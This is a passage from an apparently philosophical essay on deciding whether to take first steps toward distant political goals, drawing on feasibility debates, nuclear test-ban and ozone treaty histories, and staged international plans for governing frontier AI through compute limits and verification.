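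If the ideal society is not feasible, Wiens sees no reason to assume that it would resemble the best feasible one. The ideal society develops from different circumstances than ours, while the best feasible world develops from our own, so the two may never become alike. Nor can we assume that the same principles suit both. A rule of strict equality would have little effect on output in a society where people work hard without extra pay, but it could leave everyone poorer where people need the extra pay to work hard.

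If the ideal society is feasible, it is the best feasible world, and we should aim at it. But we would first have to find out whether it is feasible, and Wiens thinks we can't do this for goals that are distant and very different from present society. Some defenders of ideals reply that we should get as close as we can to the ideal even if we never reach it. Wiens answers, citing the theorem of the second best, that the best feasible world may not resemble the ideal at all.

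Wiens would have philosophers start from social failures, meaning conditions that are worse than some alternative we know to be feasible. They would diagnose a failure's causes, compare the possible remedies, and choose one that seems to leave room for further progress. He accepts that this could still leave a society at a local optimum, but says that people who pursue an ideal run the same risk, because they cannot see any further along the path than anyone else.

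Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, argued more broadly that ideals are uninformative about which principles to aim for in unjust conditions. After Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised his model, Wiens called their criticisms "largely correct" and offered a revised argument in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2022). He argued that to find out whether an ideal is the right long-term goal, we have to identify the best feasible state and check whether the ideal matches it. Once we have identified that state, we already have our goal, so the ideal adds no information.

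Wiens limits this conclusion to what we should *realise* in the end and leaves open what we should *try* to realise. People might do best by aiming at something they will never reach, perhaps because it inspires them. He says that anyone who believes this has to compare the likely results of aiming at the ideal with those of aiming at something else.

The revised argument does not settle the decision about the base, because that is a decision about what to try. Our campaigner also need only think that present arsenals could kill hundreds of millions of people and that abolition would remove the danger, not that a world without nuclear weapons would be perfect. Wiens could treat the arsenals as a social failure and abolition as one possible remedy, but he would still expect her to show how abolition could come about and to compare it with other remedies, such as smaller arsenals and better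 safeguards. His argument is effective against someone who moves straight from "this would be the best world" to "so we should start towards it", but much less so against someone who has compared the routes.

### Professor Procrastinate

The calculation for Celeste treated the later steps as things to predict. But some later steps are up to the person deciding whether to begin, and philosophers disagree about whether she should predict her own behaviour or resolve to behave well. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the review will never appear. If he declines, the editor will ask somebody less expert, who will write an adequate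 review on time.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, which means they judge an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists judge an option by whether it is part of the best course of action open to the agent. They say he ought to accept, because accepting and writing is the best thing he can do.

Both views have awkward consequences. If Procrastinate takes the possibilist's advice and accepts, the editor gets no review. But the actualist seems to release him from a duty because he is lazy, as if the father who stays in bed had no duty to go to his daughter's hockey game. It also sounds odd to say, as Jackson and Pargetter do, that Procrastinate ought to accept *and write*, since that is the best combination available to him, but ought not to accept.

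Gilabert is drawn to both views in another version of Celeste's case, where she has led her party for many years and has reason to fear that power will corrupt her. At her best she would achieve more than Delia, her likely successor, but Delia would probably achieve more in practice. Celeste could resist corruption, so it seems wrong for her to predict her own failure as if she had no control over it. It would also be reckless to ignore what she knows about herself. Gilabert says that even if Celeste should step down, she should regret it, try to strengthen her resolve, and work to change the party rules that make corruption tempting.

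Actualism seems to be the better guide to a decision that has to be made today. Readers will get a review if Procrastinate declines but not if he accepts. The possibilist is right that he deserves criticism for being someone who cannot safely accept, but we can agree and still advise him to decline. In practice, he will not be certain whether he would finish. If a review by him is worth 10, one by the other reviewer is worth 6, and no review is worth 0, then under the rule from Celeste's case he should accept only if his chance of finishing is above 60%.

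The dispute matters less when someone else must take the later steps. Possibilism is attractive in Procrastinate's case because whether he writes the review is up to him. Suppose a government is considering whether to close the factory that maintains its warheads, in the hope that its successor will sign a disarmament treaty before the warheads become unreliable. If the next government signs, the closure will have saved money and shown good faith. If it refuses, it may decide to build a new factory, which would cost more and might alarm rivals more than the old one did. The present government cannot sign the treaty itself, so even a possibilist should tell it to consider what its successor is likely to do, not what its successor ought to do.

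A government can often make its successors more likely to continue. Procrastinate might accept on condition that the editor telephones him every Friday, or promise to pay a penalty if he is late. Similarly, a government could fund an inspection agency for ten years in advance, or sign an agreement that requires a year's notice before anyone withdraws. Its successor could still abandon the plan, but that would take longer and be more embarrassing. An actualist has good reason to look for options like these, because they change what would actually happen.

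Successors may also have good reasons to stop. They may have learned that the plan doesn't work, or the first government may have taken the popular steps itself and left them the expensive ones. When the later steps fall to people who are not yet born, nobody can ask them whether they accept this division. If a plan requires much more of later generations than of the one that starts it, they have reason to complain and to quit.

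### The valley of transition

A plan can also fail even when everyone would prefer the end state, if conditions get worse before they get better. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called this dip the "valley of transition". Writing about socialism in the 1980s, he argued that even workers who would be better off under it might have good material reasons not to pursue it. Owners who expected to lose their firms would stop investing in them, and living standards would fall long before a socialist economy could raise them. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright called the dip a "transition trough" and considered whether a democratic government could keep its supporters until conditions improved.

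Suppose that without a reform, people's living standard is 10 in every period. With the reform, it is 10, then 7, then 6, and then 15 in every later period. These figures are invented.

| Period | Living standard with the reform | Total so far with the reform | Total so far without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 38 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 53 | 50 |

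The reform's cumulative total is 38 after four periods, compared with 40 without the reform, and 53 after five, compared with 50. An election before the end of the fifth period can end the reform. The worst time for one is just after the third period, when the living standard is at its lowest and people have lost 7 in total. By the end of the fourth period, people are living better than they would have without the reform, but their losses so far still exceed their gains.

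Suppose voters end the reform after the third period and living standards go straight back to 10. The total after five periods is then 43, which is 7 less than if the reform had never started. If the reform survives the election, the total is 3 more than if it had never started. Over five periods, the reform is therefore worth starting only if it has more than a 70% chance of surviving. Over ten periods, the gain from finishing rises to 28 and the required chance falls to 20%. A reformer who can wait for results can therefore reasonably accept more political risk than one who needs them soon.

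If the forecast is right, voters make a mistake by ending the reform after the third period, since they have already borne the losses and would have 15 from then on instead of 10. But they have only seen living standards fall. A government whose reform had failed would also say that recovery was about to begin, so voters may have no good way to tell whether the forecast is right.

Governments can try to reduce the temporary fall in living standards. If this government could borrow 3 in the second period and 4 in the third, it could keep living standards at 10 throughout. Ignoring interest, it could repay 5 in the fourth period and 2 in the fifth, and nobody would be worse off at any point than without the reform. However, it would need a lender who believed in the recovery, and lenders may doubt it as much as voters do.

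Reformers can also choose a route with a smaller valley. Laurence notes that Wright distinguished ruptural, interstitial and symbiotic strategies. A ruptural strategy breaks with existing institutions all at once. In an interstitial strategy, people build alternatives in the gaps of the present system, for example by founding worker-owned firms. A symbiotic strategy relies on reforms that also solve some problem for those in power. Wright studied small experiments, which he called "real utopias", partly to learn what might happen on a larger scale. A local experiment hurts fewer people than a national one if it fails, but reformers may learn little about the valley from it, because owners who ignore one worker-owned firm might move their money abroad if a government proposed thousands.

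Disarmament can also make two rivals less safe before it makes them safer. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when each side has thousands, but they might tempt one side to attack when each has only twenty. Both governments might be safer with no warheads and still be right to fear the last few rounds of cuts if inspectors could not reliably find hidden ones.

### Three questions to ask about a first step

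Before taking the first step, a planner should ask what it will be worth if nothing follows. The answer determines L in the earlier rule. If the first step is worth more than the alternative even when the sequence stops there, L is below zero, and the planner can go ahead with very little confidence in the later steps. A land survey could be justified even if parliament never passed the tax, because it would help the country settle boundary disputes and prepare for floods. Closing the warhead factory is different, because most of its value depends on a treaty that somebody else has to sign.

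The land survey also suggests a way to redesign a risky plan. The ministry could choose a scale and level of detail that would make the survey useful to courts and engineers, even if this cost slightly more than a survey meant only for tax. The extra spending would reduce the loss if the plan failed.

It also matters *whether anyone can undo the step*, and how much would be lost in undoing it. The calculation for the valley assumed that living standards would return to 10 as soon as voters ended the reform. If they stayed at 8 for two periods first, the loss after five periods would be 11 instead of 7. The reform would then need about a 79% chance of surviving the election, up from 70%. Barrett favours reforms that people can revise as they learn, such as laws that expire unless renewed, and contrasts them with unamendable constitutional clauses.

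Ease of reversal can also be a disadvantage. Moving warheads into storage gives a rival little reassurance, because the government could quickly take them out again. Dismantling them is more reassuring because rebuilding them would be slow and expensive. A planner may therefore want the early steps to be reversible while she is still learning whether the plan works, and the later ones to be hard to reverse once other people have to rely on them. Opening a base to inspectors is only partly reversible, since the government can send them home but they will remember what they saw.

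Finally, the planner should ask *which other routes the step would close*. Barrett describes a worry some people have about immigration and welfare. A country might do well to have both open borders and a generous welfare state, but if it opened its borders first, voters might become less willing to pay for welfare, and it would never get both. The finance ministry could make a similar mistake if it won the landowners' support for a small tax by promising to exempt farmland for ever. It would raise some revenue at once, but might have no way to tax most of the country's land later.

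L should also include these lost opportunities, because the first step should be compared with the best alternative and whatever that alternative might have led to. For the base, the alternative might be to wait a year and invite every nuclear power to help design the inspections. The government would learn something sooner by opening its base to one rival immediately, but the other powers might then refuse to join a scheme that two powers had arranged without consulting them.

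## What can be known about distant steps

Whether a government should open its base depends partly on how likely the later steps are to follow. A finance ministry can estimate such chances for its land tax because other ministries have carried out surveys and compiled registers. But nobody has abolished nuclear weapons, so the campaigner might put the chance of abolition at one in ten and the diplomat at one in a thousand, and neither could say much about how they arrived at the number. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish the question of whether people could bring something about from the question of when we are justified in thinking that they could. Some philosophers believe we are never justified in thinking this about distant goals.

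### The objection from ignorance

Feasibility is easiest to judge when we know roughly what the future will be like. Lawford-Smith returns to her unregistered Australian voters and supposes that they want to vote, have internet access and get a paid half-day off work to register. We can then be fairly sure that they will be able to vote on election day. It is much harder to judge what people *could* become able to do, especially if it depends on other people's choices. Most late steps in a long plan are like this. We can find out whether a government could open a base this year, but whether some parliament could ratify the last cuts in 2050 depends on wars, elections and inventions that have not happened yet.

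Silva reports a related worry from the British political theorist David Miller. If I took the first step towards justice today, I could not tell whether my descendants would take the rest, because they might be able to continue but decide not to. A planner can treat the next government's reluctance as a soft constraint and try to estimate it, but she can hardly do this for a government that will take office in sixty years.

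Wiens thinks it is hard to judge whether distant goals are feasible for two reasons. First, many interacting factors affect feasibility, and a choice made now can permanently close off later options, an effect social scientists call path-dependence. Second, political ideals usually differ radically from present society. He thinks people may be able to judge limited reforms over the short to medium term, because fewer things change. But he says the idea that we can estimate the feasibility of profound, long-term changes with any confidence "strains credulity".

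He also thinks philosophers usually offer the wrong kind of evidence. They often just describe how their ideal could work if, for instance, political leaders were more morally motivated than they seem to be. A good case for a distant goal would explain what keeps present arrangements in place, and how the processes needed to reach the goal would interact with those causes. A campaigner for disarmament, for example, would have to explain why armies, weapons laboratories and allies resist cuts, and what might lead them to accept cuts.

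These difficulties are serious, but the feasibility of a large change soon can be harder to judge than that of a small change far in the future. I can be fairly confident that Sweden will be able to hold a census in 2075, and much less confident that it could abolish its army next year. The hardest cases to judge combine a long wait with a large change. Silva complains that Wiens does not say how long the "long term" is, and notes that other researchers have used the phrase for anything from 10 to 140 years.

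### Laws that take effect decades later

Silva's main reply is that people can sometimes arrange a distant step now. His example is a law to reduce meat-eating by banning advertisements for meat and requiring plain packaging, as many countries do for cigarettes. He thinks such a law has very little chance of passing today, given popular culture and the power of agribusiness. But legislators could pass it as a "sunrise" law, which takes effect many years after they approve it. Voters, politicians and companies who would fight an immediate ban may tolerate one that begins in fifty years.

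A sunrise law works best where it is hard to repeal. In Britain a simple majority in the House of Commons can change any law, so a later parliament could easily repeal a sunrise law. Silva suggests that campaigners in the United States could use a constitutional amendment. He also mentions the French government's 2017 decision to ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. He thought the ban would very probably fail if it applied at once but very probably succeed in twenty years.

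This is a good answer to part of Miller's worry. With the law in place, the reform no longer needs a further step from later generations and happens unless they act to prevent it, so their laziness or indifference helps it.

But the law still has to pass, and an amendment to the US constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Silva does not show that a fifty-year delay would win over that many opponents. The law could also be repealed before the fifty years are up. Americans repealed the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the sale of alcohol, in 1933, after less than fifteen years. Silva is right that this is rare, since it is the only amendment they have ever repealed, but a law with a 1% chance of repeal each year has only about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years. Even a law that lasts would guarantee only plain packaging, which might not make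 people eat much less meat.

Some critics think sunrise laws are illegitimate, because the people who pass them may never have to live under them. Silva sets this objection aside, arguing that feasibility does not depend on morality. But the objection does bear on feasibility, since citizens who think their grandparents had no right to bind them are more likely to repeal the law. Treaties can also be undone. Governments could agree now to scrap their last warheads in 2060, but most arms-control treaties allow a party to withdraw after a few months' notice.

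The example shows that we can assess at least some long-term reforms. We can know that constitutional amendments tend to last without knowing who will be president in fifty years. But Silva admits that he cannot think of any way to assess what will be feasible in 500 years, and says this is potentially bad news for people who want political theory to guide action towards a world state or a perfectly just society.

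### Feasibility without prediction

Another response is to stop expecting feasibility judgements to be accurate forecasts. Amit Ron (2025), in *Political Feasibility: An Interpretive Approach*, argues that the usual view requires too much of political scientists, who can rarely say with confidence whether a complex plan will produce a given result. It also leaves out what the result will mean to the people pursuing it. A young woman who wants to become a doctor can estimate her chances from her grades, her family's income and whether she faints at the sight of blood. But she also wants being a doctor to mean something, such as helping people or having prestige. In ten years she may find that she no longer cares about prestige, or that it does not make up for the long hours.

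Ron thinks the feasibility of that meaning is a further question, which the woman can approach by imagining a conversation with her future self. He takes the idea from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who compared understanding an old text to a conversation with somebody whose assumptions differ from ours. To talk to her future self, she needs a plausible story about how she would come to see things differently. She has to understand what shaped her present values and what might change them, but her prediction doesn't have to be right.

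In politics the conversation is between citizens. Communists expect people to come to value cooperation over competition, and cosmopolitans expect them to care about foreigners as much as compatriots. Ron says such expectations are partly predictions about what people would value and partly claims about what they should value. Social scientists can suggest how people's outlook might change, but citizens have to test those suggestions by arguing with one another. He rejects the paternalist who says "I don't care what you think now, because you will agree with me later". He also thinks other people's objections may show that something is wrong with the goal, as well as being obstacles to it.

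Governments today may find it humiliating to let foreign inspectors into a missile base, but their successors may find it no stranger than letting them into a nuclear power station, as many governments already do. A plan for disarmament should address how that change would come about.

But it does not remove the need for prediction. Ron accepts that the medical student has to estimate her chance of qualifying, and he says that he is not offering a method for assessing feasibility. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and have good reason to think voters will respond more to arguments about its cost than to arguments about human dignity. The activists need to predict votes when they decide what to print on their leaflets. Plausible stories are also easy to produce, and one can tell equally plausible ones in which the nuclear powers do or do not learn to trust each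 other.

### Shown infeasible, shown feasible, or neither

When the diplomat says that abolition is infeasible, he may mean that he has a reason to think it cannot happen, or that nobody has given him a reason to think it can. People often use the same words for both, but the second is a finding about the arguments he has heard so far, not about abolition.

To show that a proposal is infeasible by some date, a critic has to show that no route would achieve it in time, which is hard when there are many possible routes. For example, if one route to a land tax takes twelve years of work, it cannot produce the tax within ten, whatever public opinion is like in year nine. But if the ministry could finish sooner by using owners' declarations, the critic has to rule out that route too. A supporter who wants to show that the proposal is feasible needs only one route, but she has to give good reason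 to think that somebody can complete all of it, which is hard when the route is long. Most distant political goals have many possible routes, all of them long, so usually nobody has shown whether they are feasible.

We can state this more exactly for feasibility as a matter of degree. Suppose we call a proposal feasible if its chance of success by the deadline, given that the agent tries, is at least *t*. The evidence rarely gives us a single figure, but it may support a range from a lowest credible chance *l* to a highest credible chance *u*. Then:

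- If *u* < *t*, the proposal has been shown infeasible.
- If *l* ≥ *t*, it has been shown feasible.
- If *l* < *t* ≤ *u*, neither has been shown.

Wiens's objection from complexity widens the range but does not lower it, so it cannot show that a distant ideal is infeasible, and he does not claim that it does. He concludes that we are not justified in adopting the ideal as a target, which does not prove that abolition will never happen.

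A proposal can also move from one category to another because someone finds better evidence, even if nothing else in the world changes. If engineers prove that they can detect a hidden warhead through the wall of a lorry, *l* may rise even though they could have detected one all along.

### Who has to prove what

Silva considers the argument that we may as well assume a perfectly just society is feasible, since critics cannot show that it is infeasible. Silva replies that this reasoning would also let us believe we are brains in vats, since we cannot rule that out either. The reply works just as well against the opposite assumption, that something is infeasible if nobody has shown it to be feasible.

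Nor can we set the chance at one half because we know nothing about the plan. Suppose a woman knows nothing about a plan with six steps. She could give the whole plan a chance of one half, because it will either succeed or fail. But if she gives each step a chance of one half and multiplies, the plan's chance is 1/64, or about 0.016. She is equally ignorant in both cases, and the answer depends only on how she divided up the plan. A sceptic who says that most ambitious reforms fail does better, because he offers evidence, but he should also say which reforms he counted.

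Philosophers have placed the burden of proof on different people. Wiens says that those who want to use an ideal as a target must show that it is unlikely to be infeasible. Lawford-Smith says that we should not rule out really good outcomes unless we are fairly sure that nobody can bring them about. These demands are compatible, because adopting a goal and ruling it out are different decisions. The campaigner must give the government an argument if she wants it to reorganise its defences around abolition, and so must the diplomat if he wants it to stop even discussing abolition. Carey notes that excessive pessimism is also risky, since it may lead people to settle for less and close off something better.

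Suppose the diplomat puts the chance of abolition at one in a thousand, the campaigner puts it at one in ten, and both accept that it lies within that range. The rule from Celeste's case sets a minimum chance of completing the sequence for each first step. If closing the warhead factory requires a chance of one in three, the government should keep it open, because even the campaigner's figure is too low. The government should open the base if that requires only one in five thousand, since even the diplomat's estimate is higher. The diplomat and the campaigner need to settle their disagreement only for steps whose minimum falls between their figures.

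This reasoning is easy to abuse. A campaigner could justify almost any first step, however unlikely the rest, by claiming that the end state would bring an enormous gain. But if we know too little to estimate the chance of reaching a distant goal, we probably also know too little to be sure how good it would be, or to rule out that the first step would make it less likely.

Evidence about distant steps can also come from similar attempts by others. Carey says that calling a proposal feasible sometimes means comparing it with something that has already worked elsewhere, and that precedents can give us reasons to predict success. Governments have built several international regimes in stages, and the bans on nuclear tests and ozone-depleting chemicals are two of the best documented.

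### The nuclear test ban

Governments began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests after fallout from a 1954 American explosion in the Pacific reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of control posts could police a ban. Within months, new data from American tests suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The two sides then argued for years about inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

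In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban agreement. Kennedy said his hopes had dimmed, but he had not given up. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the ones that seemed to require inspections. Each government could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space without entering the others' territory. Once they agreed on this narrower ban, their negotiators finished the text in under two weeks.

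In the preamble, the three governments said they wanted to end all nuclear tests for all time. The partial ban may not have brought this any closer. They moved their tests underground and together carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. There was also much less fallout, which had been the public's main reason to demand a ban. In 1991 other parties tried to amend the treaty into a complete ban, but an amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed.

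A less famous step did more to make a complete ban possible. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. The three governments began negotiating a comprehensive treaty the next year and gave up in 1980, but the scientists carried on, running international trials in 1984 and 1991 and beginning a third in 1995. By the time governments wanted a treaty, the group had designed and tested much of the seismic network that would monitor it. The group's work was an enabling step in Jensen's sense, and its members could do it without knowing whether anyone would use the result.

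The political will, which the scientists could not supply, came with the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and then the United States stopped testing. Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, thirty-three years after the partial ban and twenty years after the expert group began work.

The treaty had still not entered into force at the end of 2024. It can do so only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of them had not. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Yet an organisation in Vienna has built most of the monitoring network, and North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and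 2024.

Suppose someone had asked in 1976 whether a comprehensive nuclear test ban was feasible by 2000. We now know that a signed treaty was feasible, but we do not know whether a treaty in force was. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, but it could have voted the other way, so the fact that no treaty was in force by 2000 does not prove that it was impossible.

### The ozone treaties

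In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on limits, and in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 they committed to little more than research and the exchange of information. But they also agreed to start work on a protocol to control CFCs.

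Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In September 1987, thirty months after the convention, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, while developing countries got an extra ten years. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that knowledgeable observers had long thought such an agreement impossible. He had some reason to remember the odds as worse than they were, but governments had failed to agree on any limits only two years before the protocol.

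The protocol made further cuts easier in several ways. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new scientific and technical evidence. A qualified majority could vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits would bind every party without another round of ratification. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Firms that expected to lose half their market for CFCs had a strong reason to develop substitutes. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

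In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. China and India then joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1992 governments moved the deadline up to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined both the protocol and the Vienna Convention.

Nobody in 1985 could have shown that a complete phase-out by 1996 was feasible, because the substitutes were not ready and scientists had not yet established what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. Nobody needed to show it, because the convention required little of the governments that signed it, and under the protocol they could decide on each further cut when they knew more. This partly answers Wiens, since people who cannot judge a distant step may still be able to arrange for somebody to judge it later, with better evidence and the power to act on it.

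The rules for the last step also help explain why the two histories turned out so differently. A few reluctant governments could not stop the others from tightening the limits under the ozone protocol, whereas a single reluctant government among the 44 listed in the test-ban treaty can keep that treaty from entering into force.

### What two histories cannot show

These cases do not show that staged regimes usually work, because historians write about the test ban and the ozone treaties for having got far enough to be interesting. Suppose governments or campaigners proposed a hundred staged regimes and five succeeded. If historians studied those five along with five notable failures, a reader of the histories would think that half of all such plans succeed, when only one in twenty does.

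Some of the failures are well known. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control in stages, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997, much as they had done for ozone, but global emissions kept rising. The conditions that had made this sequence work for ozone were missing. CFCs came from a small number of companies that could develop substitutes, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

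The record of what observers expected has a similar bias. People remember Kennedy's pessimism in March 1963 because a treaty followed in August, but they have less reason to remember the many pessimistic remarks about disarmament that turned out to be correct. Two surprising successes show that informed people can be too pessimistic, but not how often they are.

The order of events also cannot prove that one step enabled another. The seismic experts probably made the 1996 treaty easier to negotiate, but governments might have built a monitoring network quickly without them once the Cold War ended. The partial ban came before the comprehensive one and may have delayed it. We would need to know what would have happened without each step, and two histories offer very little to compare.

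A better study would start with every staged proposal that governments made in, say, the 1950s, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened to each. It would record what people said about each proposal's chances before anyone knew the outcome.

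## Staged plans for governing frontier AI and the technical steps they need

Several people who want international rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have published plans that begin with steps governments could take now and end with regimes that no government could set up today. Like the test ban, these plans need verification, meaning ways for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it. Many of the methods they rely on are unfinished. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network had twenty years before governments adopted a treaty that needed it, and most people who want international rules for frontier AI expect to have less time.

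### Why the plans track chips

A company trains a frontier model by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips, which gradually adjust the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference and also uses these chips.

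A trained model is a set of computer files, which people can copy and hide, but the chips used to train it are much easier to find. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands uses about as much electricity as a small city, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have 1 to 3.

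Limiting computing power is an indirect way to limit dangerous abilities. Regulators might prefer to limit the abilities directly, but Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, agrees in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He says developers can predict that a model trained with ten times the computing power will be better, but not when it will start to persuade people or write code at a given human level. He calls computing power the best proxy available but warns against relying on it alone, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

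### A treaty to prevent premature superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it until doing so is safe, which they think could take decades.

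The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on GPT-4's scale.

Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because otherwise the limits on training would soon stop working. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, in a little over four years a model that had required 10²⁴ FLOP would require only 10²², and its developers would no longer need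 approval.

A technical body could revise the thresholds without a formal amendment, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits on CFCs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft adds that the body's director could make emergency changes for up to thirty days. But the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto a lasting change. The draft also shares a weakness with the comprehensive test ban, which one reluctant government can delay.

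Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical pathway of six stages, which they don't present as a recommendation. In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries also start tracking their own chips and AI research, and fund early work on verification. In stage two, they open secure channels between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and data centres. These reports depend on the tracking from stage one, since a government can't report data centres it doesn't know about.

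In stage three the two governments negotiate the limits on training and research and test ways of checking how chips are used, so engineers must have built those tools by then. The treaty takes effect in stage four. This gives people time in stage five to work on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and on dangers such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. In stage six the world builds superintelligence safely.

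The treaty is therefore transitional in Scher and colleagues' scheme, although they hope it can serve as an end goal for AI governance. It has to last only until stage six, but nobody knows how long that will be, because nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem. One of their conditions for lifting the restrictions is that alignment researchers have built up a record of success over many years.

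The stages have no dates, but there is a timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring once the treaty is in force. It starts with the largest clusters, which could complete a banned training run soonest.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
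| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These deadlines are so short that most of the work for Day 1 and Day 10 has to be done in the earlier stages. When the treaty enters into force, domestic authorities should already know where every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents is, and should have trained staff and prepared buildings to receive relocated chips. Governments that signed in a crisis without this preparation could not keep to the timetable.

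Locating chips may also be harder than the concentrated supply chain suggests. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Monitoring only new chips would miss these, and a suspicious rival would care about the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would require licences for the largest models and prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, that could escape from the computers they run on, or whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. Phase 1, Stability, sets up international institutions so that these measures survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence,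 and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

Miotti orders the plan's steps by urgency. He thinks superintelligence built today would be fatal, so the plan starts by preventing it. Once countries have done that, the main danger is that competition will break down the arrangement, and people can safely pursue the benefits only once it is stable. He calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because an exact number makes planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long. He also thinks governments need about that much time. ControlAI expects superintelligence within three to fifteen years if nobody intervenes.

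The phases overlap, because the international work has to begin almost at once. Phase 0 aims to keep the world free of superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti points out that when one company or country stops, others can carry on, so national laws alone can't achieve that aim. A government can pass its own licensing law in Phase 0, but the law will achieve the aim only if the other countries able to build superintelligence are bound too.

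Scientific work on safe AI also has to start before Phase 2. Miotti says the 20 years have to be enough both to set up the institutions and to lay the scientific foundations for safe AI. If setting up the institutions took 15 years and the scientific work started only then, five years would be left for it. Regulators also need some of the science from the start, because to license models by how dangerous they are, they have to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Miotti says nobody can do this yet. Until somebody can, Phase 0 has to rely on computing power and other rough substitutes. The plan is easier to follow if we read its phases as priorities, with work on all three starting early.

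### From domestic rules to a chip agreement

Belfield's proposals start with national law and build outwards. By 2024 several governments had begun to ask the largest AI developers for information, usually about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He would extend these requests in four phases:

- A company that now notifies the government before a large training run would later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval.
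- Reports on how it protects its models from theft would develop into compulsory security standards.
- Reports on large data centres would develop into audits of how the chips are used, and possibly inspections.
- A company that now shares the results of its safety tests would eventually need a regulator's permission to release a risky model.

Belfield numbers these as phases, but each extends a different existing requirement, and a government could work on all four at the same time.

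An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. It would grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. After the first tests of frontier models, the members would agree on safeguards at AI summits, start to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

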